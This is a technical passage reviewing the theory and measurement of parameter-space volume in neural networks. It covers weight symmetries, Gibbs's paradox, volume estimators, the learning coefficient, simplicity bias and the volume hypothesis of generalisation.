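Randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of producing redundant units, but training may produce them because a network often has more units than its task requires. If a spare unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function. If it duplicates another unit, the two can divide that unit's original outgoing weight in any proportion, again without changing the function.

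This freedom connects the isolated copies. If unit 3 is spare, with an outgoing weight of zero, its incoming weight and bias can change gradually until they match those of unit 1. Unit 1's outgoing weight can then be transferred gradually to unit 3. The function stays the same throughout, and by the end unit 3 has replaced unit 1, which is now spare. Repeating these steps can put the units in any order. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, proves that if the network has a redundant unit, a path of straight segments connects any two settings that compute the same function. If at least half the units are redundant, seven segments are enough.

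Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, count the flat pieces that make up such a connected family. They leave out sign flips, so a function that needs three units has 3! = 6 isolated settings in a network of three units. In a network of four, it has 60 flat pieces, each containing infinitely many settings. The spare unit has no outgoing weight in 24 of these pieces and duplicates another unit in the other 36.

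They also count places where training might stall. A narrower network that can't solve the task still has points where its slope is zero. Duplicating units turns each of these into many flat pieces in the wider network, and the slope there is zero too. If the task needs r units and the network has m, a stalling point of a network with r − 1 units produces

G(r − 1, m) = Σ (−1)^(r−1−i) C(r − 1, i) i^m, summed over i from 1 to r − 1,

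flat pieces, where C(r − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the r − 1 units. For a task that needs 1,000 units and a network with one to spare, that is about 250 for every flat piece of perfect solutions. With enough spare units the solutions outnumber the stalling points instead.

Şimşek and colleagues tested whether this matters in training. They used a fixed "teacher" network with four hidden units to label 1,681 inputs, then trained "student" networks from 50 random starts to reproduce the labels. Only some of the students with five hidden units reached a perfect solution, while all of those with 45 did.

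The counts explain the second result better than the first. For 45 units, the ratio of stalling pieces to solution pieces is at most (3/4)⁴⁵, or about two in a million, if the narrower networks have few distinct stalling points. For five units, the formulas give 360 solution pieces and 150 stalling pieces for each stalling point of a three-unit network, so stalling pieces outnumber solution pieces only if there are several such points. The counts also don't include the size of each piece's basin.

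ReLU networks behave similarly. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, fix all outgoing weights at one, which removes the rescaling symmetry. A student with n units, the same number as its teacher, then has exactly n! perfect solutions, and a student with one more unit has infinitely many. In earlier experiments, gradient descent often got stuck in poor minima when student and teacher were the same size. It got stuck much less often with one extra unit and never with two, in networks of up to 20 units. Safran and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, splitting a unit in two turns a poor minimum into a saddle point, where some direction still lowers the loss. This may explain why the extra units helped.

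### Gibbs's paradox

Should 3.7 billion copies of one network count as 3.7 billion solutions? Physicists faced a similar question about gases, which Saunders (2018) reviews in *The Gibbs Paradox*. Suppose the two halves of a box each hold N molecules at the same temperature and pressure, and someone removes the partition. If the gases are different, they mix, each molecule has twice as much room, and the entropy rises by 2N ln 2. If the gases are the same, nothing measurable happens, so the entropy shouldn't change. But if we count microstates by recording which molecule is where, we get the same increase of 2N ln 2.

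The usual remedy is to divide the number of microstates by N!, the number of ways to relabel N identical molecules. For two samples of the same gas, the increase is then

2N ln 2 − ln [(2N)! / (N! N!)].

With 10²³ molecules in each half, this comes to about 27, compared with more than 10²³ before the correction. Boltzmann and Gibbs both made the correction without comment. Gibbs later explained it by counting arrangements that differ only by a swap of identical molecules as one state, a view Saunders defends. Others prefer to keep the molecules labelled, pointing out that a term that depends only on the total number of molecules cancels from any entropy difference if that total is fixed.

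Whether to count the copies separately depends on the purpose. The numbering of hidden units is a storage convention, so a researcher counting mechanisms should divide by n! × 2^n. A comparison of two training procedures for the same ten-unit network can leave the copies in because this factor cancels, but it doesn't cancel when comparing networks of ten and twenty units. For a few purposes, it matters which copy we have. For example, averaging the weights of a tanh unit with those of its sign-flipped copy gives zero, which eliminates the unit.

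### Why copies are usually equally likely

Let g be a swap or a sign flip, and gθ the setting it produces from θ. The loss is the same at both points. The slope at gθ is the slope at θ with the same swap or flip applied, ∇L(gθ) = g∇L(θ), and so one step of gradient descent from gθ_t leads to

gθ_t − η∇L(gθ_t) = g(θ_t − η∇L(θ_t)) = gθ_(t+1).

Two runs that start as mirror images therefore remain mirror images at every step and end at two copies of the same solution. The basins of these copies are also mirror images, so they have equal volumes. If the initialisation gives mirror-image points the same probability density, training is equally likely to reach either copy. The argument holds for every order of the training data, so it also holds on average over orders.

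Now suppose that training can reach M different functions, each with k copies, and that it reaches function c with probability P_c. Each copy has probability P_c/k, and

S_B = ln (Mk) = ln M + ln k

S_G = −Σ k (P_c/k) ln (P_c/k) = −Σ P_c ln P_c + ln k.

If every function has k copies, both entropies rise by ln k and the gap between them stays the same. For ten tanh units, ln k is 22.04. Suppose each solution in the earlier example, which had one common solution and a million rare ones, is a function with k copies. S_B then rises from 13.82 to 35.85 and S_G from 1.71 to 23.74, so the gap stays at 12.11.

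Ratios are less reliable. Including the copies raises the ratio of S_G to S_B from 12% to 66%. In a network of 1,000 units it would be 99.8%, and someone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that training hardly favors any solutions over others.

### Where the argument fails

Some initialisations break the symmetry between equivalent copies. Yang and colleagues' initialisation for XOR treats the two hidden units alike but never gives a negative weight, so swapped copies are still equally likely but sign-flipped copies may not be. Repeatedly fine-tuning one pretrained network breaks both the swap and sign-flip symmetries, because every run starts near the same copy.

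Gradient descent breaks the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) show in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* that if we multiply the incoming weights by λ and divide the outgoing weights by λ, the gradient of the incoming weights becomes λ times smaller, whereas it would have to become λ times larger for training to preserve the rescaling. Consider a single ReLU unit with positive incoming weight w and outgoing weight u, which must output 1 when the input is 1. Every setting with uw = 1 is a perfect solution. With very small steps, gradient descent on the squared error keeps w² − u² constant, so a run that starts at w = 0.5 and u = 0.1 ends near w = 1.06 and u = 0.94. To end at w = 100 and u = 0.01, it would have to start with w² − u² near 10,000. The two solutions compute the same function, but gradient descent from a typical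 initialisation with small weights will never reach the second.

The gap between the entropies can also change if functions have different numbers of copies. In a network with four units, a function that needs all four has 24 isolated settings, and a function that needs three has 60 flat pieces. Suppose that training reaches the two functions equally often, and treat each piece, rather crudely, as one equally likely copy. Counting functions, S_B and S_G are both ln 2. Counting copies, S_B is ln 84 = 4.43 and S_G is 4.33, so a gap has appeared that has nothing to do with which function training prefers. (Adding up flat pieces of different dimensions isn't really legitimate, and a proper comparison needs a measure of volume.)

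Sareen and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may help to explain why networks tend to learn simple functions. A function that needs few units leaves more of them spare, so it has a larger family of copies. They also calculate how the chance of starting near a perfect solution changes when a network grows from n units to n + 1. With one input and one output, and starting weights drawn uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, they find that

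P_(n+1)/P_n ≥ 0.156 A (n + 1)² ((n + 1)/n)^n (ε/C)^(1/4).

Here P_n is the chance that a random start already has a loss below ε, A is the total size of the outgoing weights in the solution, and C describes how fast the loss rises in the flattest direction. The growth comes partly from the extra orderings, which contribute a factor of n + 1, and partly from the many ways to divide a unit's outgoing weight between two copies. If A and C are 1 and ε is 10⁻⁸, the bound exceeds 1 when n is 15 or more.

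This is modest evidence about training. The derivation assumes that the smaller network has no spare units, so strictly it covers only the first spare unit added. In the same example, with the remaining curvature term set to one, a 15-unit network also has only about a 10⁻⁹⁹ chance of starting within the tolerance. Networks reach their solutions by training, and Sareen and colleagues say they have not proved which minima gradient descent reaches.

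### Copies and mechanisms

Swapping two units moves their roles along with their weights, so all 3.7 billion copies of a ten-unit network share one mechanism. Spare units don't add mechanisms either. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 student networks with ten units each to match a four-unit teacher, using an activation function chosen so that, given enough data, symmetry accounts for every perfect solution. All 50 succeeded, and each of their 500 hidden units either duplicated one of the teacher's or belonged to a group with no net effect. Removing the redundancy would leave the teacher's four units in every student.

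So tanh networks with one hidden layer that agree exactly on all inputs use essentially the same mechanism. Different mechanisms, such as those of A and B, can exist because we compare networks on a limited set of inputs or accept outputs that are only approximately equal.

Even settings with the same mechanism can give different results in experiments. Sareen and colleagues trained a three-unit student in which two units, with outgoing weights of 6.62 and 3.38, replaced one teacher unit with an outgoing weight of 10. Interpretability researchers often switch off a unit to find out what it does. Switching off the teacher unit would remove its whole contribution, but switching off one of the two student units would remove about two thirds or one third of that contribution, depending on which one.

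## How is a continuous set of nearly equivalent networks measured?

Swapping hidden units gives a finite number of copies, but rescaling a ReLU unit or allowing a small error in the outputs gives infinitely many. Any continuous region of parameter space contains infinitely many settings, so counting them cannot show which of two regions is larger. Researchers instead measure volume, which requires a tolerance for output error and a reference measure on parameter space.

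### Why volume depends on the ruler

One way to get a count is to lay a grid over parameter space and count the grid points where the network behaves as required. If the network has d parameters and the grid has spacing h, a region of volume V contains about V/h^d points. In a network with a million parameters, halving the spacing multiplies this number by 2^1,000,000, or about 10^301,030. But if we divide one region's count by another's on the same grid, h cancels and leaves the ratio of their volumes.

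The ratio of two counts depends on the shape of the grid. Suppose a parameter w lies between 0 and 1, and that one behaviour requires w below 0.1 and another requires w above 0.9. A grid evenly spaced in w gives the two behaviours the same number of points. If we instead describe the same network by u = w² and space the grid evenly in u, the two ranges have lengths of 0.01 and 0.19, so the second behaviour gets 19 times as many points as the first.

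Counting only the settings that a computer can store does not avoid the problem, because such a count favours small weights. Standard 32-bit numbers are packed more densely near zero, with as many between 1/1,024 and 1/512 as between 1,024 and 2,048.

Jaynes dealt with the same difficulty in the theory of entropy. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had extended the entropy formula to continuous variables by replacing the sum with an integral. The result can be negative, and it changes when the coordinates change. Jaynes started from discrete points and let them become denser and denser. If m(θ) is the density of the points, the entropy approaches

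S = −∫ p(θ) ln [p(θ)/m(θ)] dθ,

plus a term that depends only on the number of points. A change of coordinates alters p and m by the same factor, so S stays the same. If m is itself a probability distribution, S is minus the KL divergence of p from m, and it is largest when p equals m. For a finite list of solutions, the Gibbs entropy was largest when all were equally likely. For continuous parameters, "equally likely" can only mean "distributed according to m". An "unweighted" count of parameter settings therefore already contains a weighting, which is the choice of m.

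The measured volume of a set of equivalent networks can depend heavily on how their weights are scaled. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying the incoming weights by a positive factor α and dividing the outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that this rescaling multiplies the volume of any region of weight space by α^(n₁−n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incoming and outgoing weights. For example, a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 78,400 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights. Setting α to 1.01 turns a region into one that contains exactly the same functions but has about 10^334 times the volume.

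The low-loss region around any minimum therefore has infinite volume, provided that neither layer's weights are all zero. If n₁ and n₂ differ, a suitable α makes the volume arbitrarily large. If they are equal, repeated rescaling produces infinitely many non-overlapping regions of the same volume, all connected by low-loss settings. This makes it impossible to rank minima by ordinary volume. Dinh and colleagues also show that a suitable change of coordinates can make a flat minimum sharp, or the reverse, without changing any predictions. They accept that the flat minima found in practice tend to generalise better, but they object to explaining this by flatness without specifying the coordinates.

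Measuring volume with the initialisation distribution avoids these infinities, because the volume of a region is then the probability that a network with random starting weights falls inside it. Changing coordinates doesn't affect this probability, as long as we convert the distribution too. But the measure still treats equivalent networks differently. It gives far less volume to a ReLU unit with weights of 100 and 0.01 than to its equivalent with two weights of 1. That may be reasonable if we care about training, since training starts from this distribution, but we could choose a different measure.

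### Measuring the neighbourhood of one network

Random guessing can measure the volume of a behaviour only in very small networks. For larger ones, Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and measure the region around it. Their method improves on one from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019).

The measurement starts with a tolerance, usually an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats between the outputs of the anchor and those of the altered network. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) The neighbourhood consists of all settings reachable from the anchor in a straight line without exceeding the tolerance on the way, a shape known as a star domain. It excludes the anchor's distant copies and any part of the low-loss region that a straight line from the anchor can reach only by leaving the region.

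A star domain is easy to describe by its radius r(u), the distance from the anchor to the edge in direction u. To find it, the computer picks a random direction and tries different distances, halving the range of possible answers each time. With v_d for the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, the ordinary volume of the neighbourhood is

V = v_d ⟨r(u)^d⟩,

where the average is over all directions. To use the initialisation distribution instead, the method replaces r(u)^d with an integral of the distribution's density along the line. This was necessary in practice. In a dataset of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value and the ordinary volume was infinite.

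The formula is exact, but an average over a realistic number of random directions is nearly always far too small. Consider an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 unit from its centre along half of its axes and 100 units along the others. Its volume depends on the geometric mean of these lengths, which is 10. But a random direction points partly along every axis, so the short axes limit how far it extends, and almost every measured radius is close to 1.41. The formula raises the radius to the power of 1,000, which makes the estimate too small by a factor of about 10^850. The directions that would correct the average are too rare to appear in any realistic sample.

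Taking more samples hardly improves the estimate. In a network with only 4,810 parameters, the estimate from 3,000 directions came almost entirely from the single largest value. However, the estimate is unlikely to be much too large. It is never negative and is correct on average, so the chance that it is too large by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^−m. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat it as a lower bound.

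To raise the bound, they use preconditioning, which favors directions along which the network is likely to tolerate larger changes. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P that stretches it along the flatter axes, giving v = Pu. They then measure the radius r along v and average (r/|v|)^d, where dividing by |v| corrects for the uneven sampling. P has determinant 1, so it doesn't change volumes. For the ellipsoid above, the ideal P would give r/|v| = 10 in every direction, so a single measurement would be enough.

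For a large network, the ideal P is impractical to compute. Scherlis and Belrose approximate it using a running average of the squared slope for each parameter, which Adam, a popular form of gradient descent, keeps during training. This average indicates how sensitive the loss is to that parameter. All the estimates are lower bounds, so the largest is the most accurate, which makes it easy to compare different choices of P. Scherlis and Belrose were surprised that, in the small network, a P based on the full matrix of curvatures did little better than using no P, while one based only on the curvature along each separate parameter did much better.

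### One in 10^360,000,000

Pythia is a family of language models. For its trained model with 31 million parameters, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a network drawn from the initialisation distribution has about a 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸) chance of being within 0.01 nats of the trained model. Accounting for symmetric copies would barely change the exponent, since even a factor of 10^2868, as for the tanh network with 1,000 hidden units, would change it by less than a thousandth of a percent.

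The negative logarithm of a volume is also a description length. If a sender and a receiver agree on a reference measure, the sender needs about −log₂ V bits to pick out a region of volume V, so larger regions need fewer bits. For Pythia 31M this comes to about 1.2 billion bits, or 150 megabytes. Storing 31 million 32-bit numbers takes about 124 megabytes, so sending the exact weights would take fewer bits than sending the estimated region.

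This odd result has two likely explanations. The true volume may be much larger than the estimate, and the initialisation distribution may be a poor code for a trained network because it gives very low probability to weights that training has made large. The storage format is in effect a different reference measure, which uses 32 bits for every weight regardless of its size. The figure of 3.6×10⁸ therefore depends on the reference measure as well as on the network.

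Comparisons between networks are more informative. The estimated volume of Pythia 31M dropped rapidly at the start of training and then shrank smoothly, as expected if the network's description gets longer as it learns.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. They trained both to do well on the main set of images, but "poisoned" one by also rewarding it for poor performance on a separate set. The poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller estimated volume than the normal one. Its volume was larger for much of training, when the poisoning mostly slowed its learning, but fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, just as its performance on new images also fell behind. The difference in volume appeared even when the researchers used only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behave alike.

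This is only one pair of networks, and nobody knows the true volumes. The method underestimates elongated regions more, so the poisoned network's neighbourhood might seem smaller only because it is more elongated. Scherlis and Belrose suggest checking their estimates with a slower method that combines random walks under a series of different constraints. Physicists measured the basins of jammed disks in much the same way, using springs as the constraints.

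### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, avoids some of these difficulties by asking how fast volume shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

sometimes with an extra factor that is a power of ln(1/ε). The constant c depends on the details of the region. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single trained network. Halving an already small tolerance adds λ bits to the description of the region.

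The table gives λ for four simple losses with two parameters, x and y, each confined to a fixed range around zero.

| Loss | V(ε) shrinks like | λ |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | ε | 1 |
| x² (y has no effect) | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| x⁴ (y has no effect) | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| x²y⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

A parameter contributes 1/2 to λ if the loss rises quadratically along it, less if the loss rises more slowly, and nothing if it has no effect. If the loss rises quadratically along all d parameters, λ is d/2. Neural networks usually have a lower λ because they have redundant directions.

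For Pythia 31M, however, Scherlis and Belrose found that volume shrinks roughly like ε^(d/2), as if there were no redundancy. They suggest this is because they used KL divergence instead of loss, or because the initialisation distribution limits how much flat directions can contribute. Their method of sampling random directions may also be responsible. Along almost any random direction, the divergence at first rises quadratically, so the measured radius is proportional to ε^(1/2) and its d-th power to ε^(d/2). The sample would therefore give this result even if the neighbourhood also had completely flat directions.

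Unlike volume, λ doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, as long as the change is smooth and reversible. The 1% rescaling that multiplied volume by 10^334, for example, leaves λ unchanged. Lau and colleagues prove this by noting that such a change stretches or shrinks space near the minimum by a factor that lies between two positive constants. At any tolerance, the volume therefore changes by a factor between the same two constants, which may affect c but cannot affect the exponent λ.

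This doesn't make λ a measure of how simple a function is in general. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 and output

f(x) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for f₁ and only 1/16 for f₂. If the squared difference between f₁ and f₂ averages 1 and the tolerance on the squared error is one in a million, about 42% of the range of w counts as the lookup table and only about 0.01% as the simple function. Using w⁸ itself as the parameter would give both functions a coefficient of 1/2. The proof doesn't rule this out, because that change of coordinates isn't smoothly reversible at zero. So λ depends on the architecture as well as on the function.

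### How λ can outweigh the number of copies

The learning coefficient also determines how much weight Bayesian statistics gives to a solution. A Bayesian starts with a reference measure over the parameters, called the prior, and multiplies the weight of each setting by the probability it gives to the n observed data points. If L is the average loss per data point, measured as a negative log-probability, this factor is e^(−nL). Adding up the weights around a solution gives a total Z, and its free energy is

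F = −ln Z ≈ nL + λ ln n.

With n data points, differences in loss much smaller than 1/n cannot be detected, so the relevant tolerance is about ε = 1/n, and V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ). Multiplying this volume by e^(−nL) gives the region a total weight of roughly e^(−nL) n^(−λ). Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove a matching result for codes in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. A message that first specifies a network and then uses it to encode the data needs about λ ln n nats more than a code based on the true distribution of the data.

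Suppose a network can solve a task in two ways with equal loss. Solution A's learning coefficient is 5 lower than solution B's, but B has 10²⁰ separate copies and A has only one. Counting each copy once favours B by 10²⁰ to 1. With n = 10⁶ data points, and if the other constants are equal, the lower coefficient gives A n⁵ = 10³⁰ times the weight of each copy of B, or 10¹⁰ times the weight of all the copies together.

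The result depends on the amount of data. With 10,000 data points, n⁵ is also 10²⁰, so A and B have equal weight. With less data, B has more weight. The result is also very sensitive to the loss. At n = 10⁶, A loses its advantage if its loss is 0.000023 nats per data point higher than B's, because nL is then larger by 23 and e²³ is about 10¹⁰.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values for a small network that stores six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five of them as a pentagon, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. If we put these values into the formula and ignore the other constants, the pentagon has more weight up to about 445 data points and the hexagon has more after that.

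The assumption that the other constants are equal is a strong one. If a region is 0.01% wider along each of a million parameters, its volume is about 10⁴³ times as large, which is more than the advantage of 10³⁰ in the example. With unlimited data, a difference in λ always outweighs a difference in c, because n^(−λ) keeps changing while c stays fixed. But for a network with millions of parameters and a realistic amount of data, the constants could easily matter more. They also depend on the prior, so the choice of reference measure matters again. The formula describes Bayesian statistics, and whether gradient descent gives solutions similar weights is a separate, empirical question.

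The volume very close to a solution may also be a poor guide to the volume further away. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, measured how much low-loss volume surrounds trained networks of about 2,500 parameters at a range of distances. They gave settings with a lower loss more weight instead of using a sharp tolerance. They trained some networks on data where neighbouring points mostly had the same label and others on data with thoroughly mixed labels. Mixed labels made the volume fall more steeply, but mainly close to the trained network. Further out, it fell at nearly the same rate for all the datasets. They conclude that no single measure of flatness can describe the neighbourhood of a trained network.

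### Looking for structure with λ

Mathematicians have exact values of λ only for a few kinds of network, such as linear ones. For some networks with one hidden layer they have only upper bounds, which *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) extends to a wider range of activation functions. For other networks, researchers have to estimate it. The method of Lau and colleagues starts at the trained network w* and takes a random walk. The slope of the loss pulls the walk downhill, noise pushes it around, and a spring-like force keeps it near w*. The estimate is

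λ̂ = nβ [⟨L(w)⟩ − L(w*)],

where ⟨L(w)⟩ is the average loss during the walk and β = 1/ln n sets how strongly the walk prefers low loss. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds about 1/2, and flat directions add nothing. The estimates were accurate for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

Urdshals and colleagues looked for an independent check on language models. If a solution has more room around it, its weights should tolerate being stored less precisely, and in theory each parameter needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. They rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training (R² = 0.98). This is encouraging, but both quantities rise during training, so a strong correlation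 between checkpoints of the same model is weaker evidence than it looks. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

Interpretability researchers would like λ to reveal something about mechanisms. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) calculates it for individual attention heads, the units within a language model's attention layers. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) made the most direct comparison between λ and a known mechanism in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, chooses the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. By switching components off and altering their outputs, they identified 26 of the model's 144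 components as carrying out the task.

They then estimated λ for every component. In the fully trained model, switching off components with a higher λ generally had a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the mechanism.

Ji and colleagues also followed the components through 154 checkpoints, using a simpler measure, the total curvature of a component's neighbourhood. Changes in a component's curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. But most of this reflected a trend across the whole model, since comparing each component's curvature with the typical importance of all the components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. Total curvature was therefore a better guide to when the model was changing than to which component was responsible.

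Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ. In Pythia-1B, the standard random walk moved each weight by several times its typical size, so the networks it visited no longer made the same predictions. A spring strong enough to prevent this held the walk so tightly that the loss hardly influenced it. When they used only settings that preserved the predictions, ordinary curvature almost entirely determined the estimate. In one test, the correction for everything else was typically about 0.03%.

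Even then, the estimate did not converge, but kept rising as the effective tolerance became stricter, because there was no clear gap between directions that the data constrain and those they leave free. At the tolerances that could be examined, the number of constrained directions in Pythia-1B therefore depended on how strict the definition of "constrained" was.

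## Does training favour solutions that fill more of parameter space?

The volume of a region is the chance that a network with random parameters falls in it. Training starts from random parameters, but gradient descent then changes them without measuring the volume of any region. Training could still end in different regions roughly in proportion to their volume. Researchers first studied what networks compute before any training.

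### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, studied a ReLU network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If random parameters made all of these equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions turned up again and again. Ranked from most to least common, their frequencies closely followed Zipf's law,

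P(r) = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(89r),

where r is the function's rank. By this formula the most common function takes up about 1% of parameter space, the second half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. Extending the curve to all 2¹²⁸ functions gives a range of 39 orders of magnitude. That figure is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws can reveal a range of at most ten.

Counting each function once gives an entropy of ln 2¹²⁸ ≈ 89. If the law held for every function, weighting each by its share of parameter space would give about 49. The effective number of order 2 would be about 4,800, so two random networks would compute the same function about once in 4,800 tries.

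The common functions were also simple. A standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the function's 128 answers. Nobody can calculate it in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it from how well the list of answers compresses. A theorem about a wide class of input–output maps suggests that

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b),

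where a and b depend on the network but not on the function. This limits how common a complex function can be. It doesn't prove that a given network prefers simple functions, but the random draws showed that this one does. The tendency is known as simplicity bias.

Each simple function is common among random networks, but there are few simple functions, since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested how strong the bias towards simple functions has to be to offset this growth. They used ten-layer tanh networks, in which a wider spread of random weights weakens the bias. With a spread of 1, a function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), which cancelled the growth in the number of functions, so a random network was about equally likely to have any level of complexity.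 With a spread of 8, the simplest functions still had about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but there were so many complex functions that random networks nearly always computed one of them.

The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked with equal probability from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing. So from an unweighted count of functions, we would expect networks not to generalise at all.

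Changing the spread of the weights also changes where gradient descent starts, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of volume. But the researchers also predicted the results without training, by combining the share of parameter space that functions of each complexity occupy with an estimate of how often those functions fit the data. The prediction captured the main differences between the two kinds of trained network. The version published in 2025, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, concludes that the bias toward simple functions needs a specific strength, enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

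### A million trained networks

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard and colleagues, 2020) reports the most detailed early comparison of training with volume. The team trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image collection. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. They trained the network a million times on the same 10,000 images, stopping each run when the network had learned all of them, and recorded its answers on 100 new images. About 10³⁰ sets of answers were possible.

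They compared these runs with a million samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that results from drawing random parameters and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. Sampling this way would take far too long, so they approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for a given function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error on new images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Other network designs, datasets and training algorithms gave similar results.

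Some of this agreement follows from accuracy alone. Any two methods that get fewer than two images in 100 wrong will concentrate on the small group of functions close to the correct one. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole set of answers was roughly the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. The match across hundreds of functions therefore largely reflects the same images being hard for both methods. That could happen for reasons unrelated to volume, such as some digits being badly written.

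The comparison also covers only common functions. Neither sample contained networks that fit the training data but got most new images wrong, so the comparison doesn't show whether their probabilities match too.

### Fair between regions, unfair within them

These results led to the volume hypothesis, the claim that training favours some solutions mainly because they fill more of parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several versions. In the strongest, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability density of ending at any parameter setting depends only on its loss and on the initialisation distribution. They think this version is probably false for real networks, and a simple example shows how it can fail.

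Take two parameters, x and y, with the loss

L = ½(x² + 4y²).

This is a single bowl, four times as strongly curved along y as along x. Suppose runs start from a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in both directions. After time t, gradient descent with very small steps has multiplied x by e^(−t) and y by e^(−4t). The cloud of runs is then e^(3t) times as wide along x as along y, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and 400 times at t = 2. Under a Bayesian posterior based on plenty of data, settings with equal loss are about equally likely, so the cloud would be only twice as wide along x as along y. Gradient descent therefore makes the cloud much flatter than the posterior does, and the gap grows with time.

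If training includes random noise that is equally strong in every direction, the distribution of trained networks settles into the Bayesian posterior. SGD's noise is stronger in directions where the loss curves steeply, so the distribution of networks trained with SGD still differs from the posterior.

Everything in this example happens inside one bowl. A weaker version of the hypothesis allows for such distortions and claims only that training is fair between regions: the total probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to its volume, however the runs are distributed inside it. Scherlis and Belrose also propose a version that tolerates some unfairness between regions. For two regions A and B that fit the training data,

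ln [P(A)/P(B)] = ln [V(A)/V(B)] + ln [D(A)/D(B)],

where P is the probability that training ends in a region, V is the region's volume under the initialisation distribution, and D = P/V measures how strongly training concentrates runs there. Before training, P equals V and the last term is zero. The claim is that the volume term remains the larger of the two at the end. Suppose A has 10³⁰ times the volume of B but training concentrates runs in B 10¹⁰ times as strongly. Training is then very unfair, yet it still reaches A 10²⁰ times as often, and the hypothesis holds in this form.

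Most experiments have tested a different claim, the volume hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) define it as the claim that networks that generalise well fill most of the volume occupied by networks with no training errors. If so, a solution chosen at random from that volume should do about as well on new data as a trained one. They regard the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, because how well a region generalises depends on the function to be learned, while simple functions fill more space whatever that function is.

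### Guess and check

The most direct test is to draw random parameters until a network fits the training data. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues tried this "guess and check" method on small tasks and found that the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Two years later Peleg and Hein found that guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, because extra width improved gradient descent but not guessing. They argued that confounding factors explained the earlier result, including how the networks were initialised and how their loss was normalised. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) summarises the dispute.

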